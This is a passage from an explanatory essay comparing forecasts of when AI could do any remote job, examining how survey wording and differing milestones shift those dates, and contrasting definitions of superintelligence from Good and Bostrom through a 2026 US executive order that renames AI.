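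Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model that estimates how much computing power it would take to train AGI and when developers will have that much, but they disagreed about the numbers. Kokotajlo thought that developers could do nearly all of the training on very short tasks and add a small amount on long ones. Cotra had come to agree with much of this. But according to Habryka and colleagues, she expected AGI to require larger models and more tinkering, because language models were still bad at learning a new skill from a few examples and behaved erratically when given strange inputs.

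She also gave more weight to what the participants called "schlep", the tedious work of turning an impressive demonstration into something people can use. In 2023, products built on language models had only reached the level she had imagined for 2021. Kokotajlo admitted that he had underestimated this problem but thought it would delay AGI by only a few years, because AI companies could use new systems internally long before they had a polished product. He worked at OpenAI and guessed that his team could work about ten times as fast with AI engineers that thought at ten times human speed. Cotra expected a smaller speed-up at first, because a company would have to reorganise its work around such engineers.

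Cotra also pointed out that uncertainty is lopsided when a forecast is only four years away. The date has little room to move earlier, but it moves later if any step turns out harder than expected.

Erdil disagreed for a different reason. He gave about a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, his forecast would have been close to Cotra's. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it to take much longer. This doubt could put his median at 2063, 27 years later than Cotra's, even if he accepted all her numbers. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2063. His median then implies only a 10% chance by that date if the model is wrong (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%).

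All three said they would shorten their forecasts substantially if AI became much better at transferring skills, for example if it could train on one genre of video game and then quickly learn another. GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is arguably evidence of such an improvement, although its training covered far more than one genre.

### Where the three stand now

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, or around 2045. That is 18 years earlier than his 2023 median, even though full automation is a slightly stricter threshold than the 99% he used then. He gave about a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years.

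In his main argument, Erdil estimated from Dingel and Neiman's wage figures that remote work costs employers about $20 trillion a year worldwide. He then used the sales of the chipmaker Nvidia to estimate when the AI industry's revenue would reach that figure. It would take seven or eight years if sales kept growing at the same percentage rate, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

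He also expects AI to lose much of its speed advantage on harder work. By his estimate, computers are about 1,000 times as fast as people at translation but less than ten times as fast at tasks such as researching a report.

Kokotajlo now publishes forecasts with the AI Futures Project, whose main milestone concerns software engineering rather than remote jobs in general. This milestone, the "automated coder", is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's forecasts had since moved slightly earlier.

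In the update's simple version of the calculation, Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies are currently twice as fast as they would be without AI, which is a gain of 1. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The result isn't very sensitive to the starting point. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast today, the top of the range METR measured in a study that it thinks understates the effect, the date would move to about spring 2029. A longer doubling time would matter more, because it would apply to every doubling.

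An AI that could replace a company's programmers might still be useless in a call centre, so Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder doesn't tell us when AI could do any remote job. The group uses "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than doing 99% of remote jobs. Its forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. The group explicitly adopted this assumption only in its latest update. Its earlier published explanation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none.

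Cotra has moved towards shorter timelines too. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year AI would do nearly all AI research and development, a 5% chance that it would outperform top human experts, and a 2.5% chance that it would be self-sufficient, meaning it could survive without people. Soon afterwards, in a post on the same blog, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Since she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, she presumably expects AI that can do remote work before the mid-2030s.

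### One group, different milestones

In her January forecasts, Cotra gave one milestone four times the probability she gave another for the same deadline. Several surveys show that groups' forecasts also depend on the milestone.

The largest difference comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. It asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and it moved to 2042 in a later one.

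The 69-year gap is strange because an occupation consists largely of tasks, and it is hard to see why machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could not do every occupation. AI Impacts did not know the cause but suggested several possibilities. The researchers may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". They may have imagined companies actually replacing their workers, although the question was only about feasibility. Those asked about occupations had also just considered several specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder.

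A job involves more than its separate tasks, so occupations could reasonably take longer, but an extra 69 years is hard to believe. The answers probably depend more on what each word brings to mind than on when either event will happen.

Differences between milestones in other surveys are easier to understand. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, as measured by METR's time horizon, but didn't expect AGI until 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2028 and 2047.

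In July 2026, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. Only the second definition requires the system to assemble a model car.

| Forecasters | Easier milestone | Harder milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task: 2047 | Every occupation: 2116 | 69 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks: 2030 | AGI: 2050 | 20 years |
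| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks: 2028 | AGI: 2047 | 19 years |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI: 2028 | General AI: 2032 | 4 years |

In 2023, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts differed by 36 years under the same definition. Changing the milestone can therefore move a forecast by as much as changing the forecaster, and in the AI Impacts survey it moved the forecast by almost twice as much. Most of the gaps between milestones reflect real differences in difficulty, since eight hours of programming is easier than every office job. Confusion arises when people compare one person's date for the easier milestone with another person's date for the harder one and treat the difference as a disagreement about AGI.

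FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts by 15 people and groups, including Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo. It applies one definition to all of them, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but describes this as "a bit of a stretch" for some. The comparison is more reliable for showing how forecasts changed than for comparing their dates, because a forecaster can move the date while keeping their own definition. Every forecaster in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved the date earlier.

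### What a median of 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it does not mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. The institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It also asked when this would happen if it happened before 2100, and the median answer was 2050.

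To get the overall chance by a given year, one multiplies the two probabilities:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100) × P(AGI before 2100) = 50% × 80% = 40%

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those figures gives a date of about 2057. Leaving out the condition therefore makes the forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

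These results are approximate because they combine the medians of a panel. For example, three panelists might give AGI before 2100 an 80%, 100% and 50% chance and, if it does come by then, a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 72%, 50% and 10%, so their median is 50%. Finding the panel's true median would require multiplying each person's two estimates before taking the median.

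In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is 16 years earlier than the experts' 2050, or about 23 years earlier than their overall median of 2057. Part of the gap must be due to the definitions. Alexander's AGI must be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, while the institute's must outperform nine in ten professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation. But he also expects fast progress, because AI has been completing longer and longer tasks and may speed up its own development. Finding out how much each matters would require asking Alexander and the experts for forecasts under both definitions.

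A forecaster can give two dates for the same definition of AGI. Alexander's median is 2034, but in his most likely scenario AGI arrives in 2031. The median is later because it also reflects the possibility that AI progress stalls for decades. If another forecaster's median were also 2034, comparing it with Alexander's 2031 date would wrongly suggest that they disagree by three years.

### Being able to do a job and actually doing it

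All of these dates are for when AI will be able to do the work, except perhaps where respondents misread the question. Forecasts of when AI will be doing the work are later. Alexander thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that it will be within ten years. Adding that ten-year median to his median date for AGI, about 2034, gives roughly 2044.

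He bases the ten years on personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far. It might also speed up its own adoption, because a company that buys an AI able to do any office job can have it set itself up. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer delay.

The two kinds of date can be even further apart for bets and policies that depend on employment. If Alexander's two estimates are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then takes over half of knowledge work within three years is about 6% (25% × 25%). Someone who accepted his 25% chance of AGI by 2027 would therefore be wrong to bet at those odds that office employment will have collapsed by 2030.

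Economists expect a particularly slow effect on employment. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and four other groups to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. Even then, the economists expected the share of American adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

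They may still have expected the AI to replace most office workers, because people who lose a job can find another kind of work. Either way, their forecasts show that a date for AGI can't be turned directly into a date for mass unemployment. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will exist. Even a precise definition of AGI would therefore leave most of that disagreement in place.

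### How the wording of a question affects the answer

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the scenarios and how the institute reported the answers.

The post argues that the slow scenario is very ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists were not offered a scenario in which AI hardly improves. People's estimates tend to drift towards figures or examples they have just seen (anchoring), so if the least ambitious option is close to AGI, panelists may come to regard that much progress as the minimum.

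One of the survey's authors, speaking personally and not for the institute, replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that best matched their expectations, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose that scenario. The author added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The critic answered that asking for the best match doesn't prevent anchoring, and that the only way to measure the effect is to ask two versions of the question and compare the answers.

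The critic is right about the test, since AI Impacts would not have found its 69-year gap if it had asked only about tasks. The post gives a more extreme example from an earlier survey by the institute about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The institute's author reasonably replied that very small probabilities are a special problem. Forecasts of AGI don't usually involve them, so the example shows that wording can change answers enormously, but not how much it affected the three scenarios.

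The criticism of the reporting was more clear-cut. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but it reported the average answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, doesn't mean giving her a 55% chance of winning the election. Similarly, two panelists could both answer 30% for the slow scenario, even if one was almost certain of that figure and the other thought it only slightly more likely than not to be right.

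The author at first defended calling the figures probabilities, but the institute later changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same correction to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake by asking for a probability, but the result still depends on the panel's vote. If an AI met every condition in 2045 but the panel argued about it until 2050, the correct answer to the institute's question would be 2050.

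## What is superintelligence?

Most definitions of superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), require it to surpass people in virtually all cognitive fields. They differ on which people it must surpass and by how much. The least demanding require it to be better than any single person. One of the most demanding requires it to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so its use of the term probably covers simple systems such as spam filters.

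### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to outperform the best chemist at chemistry and the best negotiator at negotiation. Good was especially interested in machine design, because a machine that far surpassed people at it could design an even better machine.

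The word "all" makes Good's definition very strict. A machine that far surpassed everyone at science, law, business and art but was mediocre at humor would not be ultraintelligent.

### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed this condition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which applies the term to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". A machine that far surpassed humans at nearly everything but told mediocre jokes would qualify. The definition doesn't require the intellect to be a machine or to be conscious, and it doesn't depend on how the intellect works.

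Bostrom describes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A copy of a human mind that ran 10,000 times as fast would get through a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. It would also find the world extremely slow. A supplier who took a day to answer an email would keep it waiting for what felt like 27 years.
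- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any mind or organisation that exists today. Bostrom imagines a planet like Earth with a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton, hundreds of thousands of Newtons would be alive there at once.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The usual comparison is with other animals. A million chimpanzees with a million years to work on it could not write a tax code, because they lack the kind of thinking it requires. A quality superintelligence might have ideas that people would similarly never reach, however many of them tried.

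These forms suit different problems. A collective does well when it can divide the work, as in checking every line of a large program for errors. It does less well when one member has to hold the whole problem in mind and see what everyone else has missed. Bostrom thought any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so the differences might not last.

Bostrom's forms of superintelligence still matter for deciding which systems count as superintelligent. A copy of an average accountant's mind that ran 10,000 times as fast could do a year's work in under an hour, but it might never prove a theorem that had defeated the best mathematicians. It would get more done than any person without necessarily being able to solve harder problems. Whether it counts as superintelligent depends on whether "cognitive performance" in Bostrom's definition includes speed. His first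 form, speed superintelligence, implies that it does.

### Chalmers's AI+ and AI++

Another philosopher, David Chalmers, distinguished three levels of machine intelligence in a 2010 paper on the singularity, the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent machines. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. An AI++ would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

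Chalmers uses these levels to argue that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Someone can accept one step of this argument and reject the next. For example, a person could consistently expect machines somewhat smarter than Einstein but doubt that anything could be as far above Einstein as he was above a mouse.

Chalmers's comparison with a mouse shows how large a gap he had in mind, but it provides no way to measure that gap. No test produces useful scores for both a mouse and a physicist, so nobody could tell from a machine's test scores whether it was halfway to AI++ or already past it.

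### Attempts to set a threshold

More recent definitions are meant to specify how much better than humans a superintelligence must be. The simplest is the top level of Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, where a general system counts as ASI if it outperforms every human, even slightly. If the best radiologist in the world detected 96% of tumours and an AI detected 97% with no more false alarms, the AI would meet the standard for that task.

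The AI Futures Project defines an ASI as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. For example, if the best human chess player is rated 2,850 and the median professional 2,500, the gap is 350 points, so the AI would need to be rated 700 points above the best human, at 3,550. Under the rating formula, the best human would then be expected to score fewer than two points in 100 games against it.

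Most work has no such ratings, so the answer depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose the median engineer produces 10 good designs a year and the best produces 20. The best engineer leads by 10 designs, so an AI with twice that lead over the best engineer would produce 40. The gap can also be measured as a ratio. The best engineer is twice as productive as the median, so doubling the gap means multiplying by two twice, which gives 80. The definition is still useful because it gives a rough idea of how large a lead counts as "far".

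The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has a looser standard, describing superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, organised the statement. Its signatories, who included AI researchers, Nobel laureates and former national security officials, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

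"All humans" in the statement could mean each person separately or everyone together. The ambiguity hardly matters in an appeal that people sign to express a concern, but it would matter a great deal in a law, because a company accused of breaking the prohibition would argue that its system outperforms any one scientist but not a whole laboratory.

### Ten thousand experts and ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper comes mostly from Google DeepMind, and its co-authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed the formula for universal intelligence.

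They compare an ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group in a tenth of the time or less.

The year 2010 fixes the standard, as the 2025 baseline does in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. Without a fixed date, the experts could spend their ten years building an ASI and have it solve the problem. No AI could ever count as superintelligent, because the human team would always have an equally good one. Genewein and colleagues judge that tens of thousands of people starting from 2010 could not build an ASI in ten years.

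A larger team doesn't always do better work, so Genewein and colleagues compare the AI with the best result that people recruited from all of humanity could achieve, working alone or in a team of whatever size suits the task. An ASI would therefore have to write a better poem than the best poet could and develop a better airliner than the whole industry could.

Nobody could run this test, since it would take tens of thousands of experts willing to give up modern computers for a decade. The paper doesn't depend on it, because Genewein and colleagues regard intelligence as a continuum and argue that the exact thresholds matter less than a large distance between AGI and ASI. That is reasonable for a paper about how AI might get from one to the other, but settling a bet or enforcing a ban would require a more precise threshold.

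Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which an AI is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of humans. Chess suggests why this sets a higher bar. For some time after programs could beat every grandmaster, a person working with a program could still do better than the program alone. They rejected this definition partly because its name is misleading. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, somebody would still have to direct the ASI towards results that people find worthwhile.

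### How far apart the definitions are

The table starts with definitions that compare the AI with individuals and ends with those that involve groups. Within each kind, the margin roughly increases from top to bottom.

| Definition | Whom the AI must surpass | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's AI+, 2010 | The most intelligent human | Any amount |
| DeepMind's top level, 2023 | Every individual human | Any amount |
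| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | "All humans", separately or together | "Significantly" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | "Greatly" |
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest person at each activity | "Far" |
| AI Futures Project | The best humans | Twice their lead over the median professional |
| Chalmers's AI++, 2010 | The most intelligent human | As far as that human surpasses a mouse |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Reliably better, in a tenth of the time |
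| "Human obsolescence" | The same AI with human help | Human help adds virtually nothing |

An AI can be better than every human at a job and still be far less capable than a large organisation. As a rough example, suppose 20,000 experts need ten years to design a new airliner, a total of 200,000 expert-years. An AI that did the work of four experts, and did it slightly better than any of them, might be the best aircraft engineer in the world, but it would need 50,000 years to design the airliner alone. To be an ASI in the sense used in *From AGI to ASI*, it would have to produce a better design in one year, which means doing the work of 200,000 experts.

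For a problem that a team can't divide up, the gap is much smaller. If one brilliant mathematician is as likely to prove a theorem as 20,000 mathematicians are, an AI slightly better than that person meets the standard for quality and only has to be ten times as fast. But an ASI has to succeed at virtually all tasks, including the ones where large teams help most. Running many copies of the AI could also narrow the gap, but only to the extent that the copies can coordinate.

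Expert-level AI, which equals top human experts across fields without far surpassing them, falls between AGI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, although it falls short of their own definition. The argument for including it is that no single person has such a range of expertise. But hospitals, law firms and engineering companies together already provide that range, so it could be argued that the AI would add convenience and speed but no ability that society lacks.

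### Why AlphaGo and AlphaFold don't qualify

AI surpassed people in particular fields long before anyone claimed to have built a superintelligence. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. People could not do this reliably by reasoning alone, so biologists used to spend months or years in the laboratory determining a single shape.

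AlphaGo and AlphaFold are not superintelligences, because each works in only one field. AlphaGo can't explain the rules of Go to a beginner, and AlphaFold can't write a grant application for the research it supports. Genewein and colleagues say their definition excludes both.

Breadth matters to the definition because a narrow program depends on people for everything outside its field. With AlphaFold, for example, someone has to decide which protein to study, notice that a prediction looks wrong, and work out what to do with the result. A program's breadth doesn't determine its importance, though. AlphaFold has probably done more for biology than a system slightly better than average at everything would have. A narrow program could also be more dangerous than a broad one if, say, its field were breaking into computers.

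An AI can be superhuman in many fields without being superintelligent. Current AI models are superhuman in many respects, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AGI to be superhuman at many tasks too. The same system might still be worse than an ordinary office worker at others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that preceded Elon Musk's claim in November 2026 could not establish that superintelligence had arrived, because even an AI that far surpassed every living mathematician would have shown this in only one field.

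Most definitions of superintelligence allow for a few weaknesses with words such as "virtually" or "essentially". These qualifiers are necessary because humans can already do some tasks as well as they can be done. In noughts and crosses, for example, any careful player, even a child, can always force a draw, so a superintelligence could not beat them.

### Neither all-knowing nor all-powerful

An intelligent system can't do better than the best possible solution to a problem (noughts and crosses is a trivial example), and for some problems even the best solution is poor.

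Long-range weather forecasting is an example of a problem that would limit even a superintelligence. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a good forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A superintelligence might build better instruments and use their data better than any meteorologist, but it could not calculate next year's weather from measurements too imprecise to determine it.

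Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical upper limit for any intelligent system, an imaginary agent called AIXI that by definition gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so every real system, including an ASI, falls short of it. Even AIXI is not all-knowing, because it has to learn about its environment from what it observes. Researchers can use it to work out the most that any system could learn from a given amount of data.

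Intelligence doesn't guarantee power over the physical world either. Genewein and colleagues list feats that people often expect of superintelligence, such as curing ageing, uploading human brains and building structures around the sun to capture its energy. They argue that even AI far beyond human level would not make these feats certain, though they don't claim that any are impossible. A superintelligence would be much more likely than people to find a treatment for ageing if one is physically possible, but if none is, it could at most find that out sooner.

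### Personal and medical superintelligence

Companies also use the word for products that may not meet any of these definitions. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that the company wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its user well and helps them achieve their goals. An assistant could remember someone's plans, organise their week and give good advice without surpassing the best expert in any field. The phrase mostly describes whom the system would serve, though Zuckerberg may also want to build AI that surpasses everyone.

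Microsoft uses the phrase "medical superintelligence" for AI that diagnoses illness better than doctors do, a definition that requires less breadth. Medicine is a far wider field than Go, but a system that surpassed people only in medicine would have more in common with AlphaFold than with anything Good or Bostrom described.

### Executive Order 14434

The biggest change in usage came from the US government. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The term already had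 an established meaning, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*.

The order uses the term differently. Its definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, makes "Super Intelligence" cover whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, describes a machine-based system that pursues objectives people have set and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The legal definition doesn't mention human ability. A program that recommends films meets it, and a spam filter probably does too.

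The order has little direct legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private companies and has no penalties. Existing regulations and contracts keep the old term.

It could matter more if the legal definition of artificial intelligence changes. The order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider. The draft must come with an assessment of whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the current one. There was no sign of a published draft by early December, but the order doesn't require publication, so the adviser may have delivered it privately. Only Congress can turn the draft into law. If it adopted a broader or narrower definition of artificial intelligence,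 that would change which products fall under every federal law that relies on the current one.

Agencies have adopted the new name unevenly. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) reports that the immigration agency ICE asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance, while the Pentagon announced a project in the old terms the day after the order. Politicians have been slower. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* cites a Washington Post analysis that found the new term in only one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians.

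Trump said in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. On 3 December the SEC published a statement by its chief accountant on the "responsible use of super intelligence in financial reporting", which by the order's definition means AI (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

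The two meanings are easy to confuse. The Daily Beast also reports that the head of the FBI claimed a 605% increase in the bureau's use of "super intelligence" to catch criminals. In the government's sense, the FBI uses AI about seven times as much as before, whereas in Bostrom's sense, the claim would mean that the FBI already had machines far smarter than any detective and now uses them more.

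## Why is AI that can do any remote job not the same as superintelligence?

An AI meets the remote-worker definition of AGI if it can do any remote job at least as well as the people who do it, but a superintelligence must be far better than the best people in virtually every cognitive field.

An AI that can do any remote job could still turn out to be superintelligent in practice. It would have the skills of hundreds of professions, think faster than a person and run in as many copies as its owner could afford. Whether that would already make it superintelligent depends largely on which problems need better thinking rather than just more of it.

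### A minimum and a margin

The two conditions can be written like this:

- Remote-worker definition: A(j) ≥ W(j), for every remote job j
- Superintelligence: A(f) ≥ B(f) + m, for virtually every cognitive field f

A is the AI's performance, W is the performance of the workers it has to match, B is the performance of the best person, and m is a large margin.

A superintelligence would have the cognitive ability for nearly any remote job. Each job draws on certain fields, such as arithmetic, law and writing, and a superintelligence would be better at them than the best person, who is at least as good as an ordinary worker. It might still fail at a few jobs, such as comedy writing, because most definitions allow it to be weak in some fields. It could also be too expensive to meet a version of the remote-worker definition that limits cost.

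An AI that can do any remote job isn't necessarily a superintelligence. An AI exactly as good as the median worker in every remote job would meet a version of the definition that uses the median, but it wouldn't be a superintelligence, because the best people in each field would be better than it. Employers could replace many workers with it, but a single copy running at human speed would only do things that people already do.

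### Three systems in five professions

This table shows scores for three hypothetical AI systems, All-rounder, Prodigy and Polymath. The median worker in each profession scores 100, and the best person in the world scores 200.

| | All-rounder | Prodigy | Polymath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Programmer | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Translator | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Contract lawyer | 100 | 40 | 400 |
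| Call-centre operator | 100 | 40 | 400 |
| Average | 100 | 256 | 400 |
| Can do all five jobs? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Superintelligent? | No | No | Yes |

If these five professions represented all cognitive fields, All-rounder and Polymath could do every job, but only Polymath would be superintelligent. Prodigy has a higher average than the best person in any of the professions, but it couldn't do a call centre job. Both definitions depend on an AI's low scores more than on its average, but superintelligence requires those scores to be much higher.

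Prodigy might still matter more than All-rounder. A programmer far better than anyone alive could probably write software that no company can write today, while All-rounder would only supply more of the work that companies already buy.

### When the worst ability reaches the minimum

Like Prodigy, the AI systems of 2026 are uneven. They excel at mathematics but often fail at ordinary freelance projects. The first AI to meet the remote-worker definition will therefore probably resemble an improved Prodigy. If developers raised Prodigy's two scores of 40 to 100, it could do all five jobs, and it would already be far ahead of everyone in three of them.

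A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 remote occupations and the AI's ability varies across them along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. One unit is the standard deviation of ability among human workers in an occupation, so an AI one unit above the median is better than about 84% of the people in that occupation.

The lowest of 1,000 values on a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the average. So when the AI reaches the human median in its worst occupation, it is about 3.2 standard deviations above the median in a typical one, and only about one worker in 1,700 is better. In its best occupation, it is about 6.5 standard deviations above the median, which is probably better than anyone alive.

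In an occupation with 100,000 workers, the best worker is typically about 4.4 units above the median, so the AI in this example is an outstanding professional in a typical occupation, but not the best. If its ability varied twice as much between occupations, it would be 6.5 units above the median in a typical occupation and would surpass the best worker in most occupations. How close the first AGI comes to superintelligence therefore depends partly on how much its ability varies between occupations, which nobody has measured.

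The model may exaggerate the effect. Developers have a strong incentive to fix the weaknesses that keep their AI from doing more jobs, which would improve its worst abilities faster than its best ones. Some routine jobs also leave little room to outperform a good worker. For example, an AI can't record an invoice more accurately than a worker who records it correctly.

### Is AGI superintelligent by definition?

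The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He defines an AGI as a system that can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't qualify, because they can't learn to do some things that existing programs can, such as estimating from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke, or working out a password from the sound of typing. An AGI in his sense could do all of this and everything people can do, so it would be superintelligent from the start.

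Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut the fibres from one eye and reconnected them in a random order, all the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun thinks the person would never learn to see well through that eye, even if the operation took place in infancy. Human vision works because the brain starts with suitable wiring, not because people can learn to interpret any signal.

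This is a good argument that human intelligence isn't completely general, but it doesn't affect the remote-worker definition, which requires only that AI can do what human workers can do. Yampolskiy calls a system with that range "human-level AI" and accepts that it may fall short of AGI as he uses the term, so the disagreement here is about what "AGI" means.

An AI that can do any remote job need not be a genius, even though theoretical physics is mostly remote work and some theoretical physicists are geniuses. The AI only has to match the workers that each version of the definition compares it with, and the median physicist will never discover anything like relativity. Under the 2023 version, which requires AI to replace 99% of remote jobs, it could even fail at the jobs of the most gifted 1%. An AI that equaled the best living physicist would still not have far surpassed her, as superintelligence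 requires.

### The advantages of a digital mind

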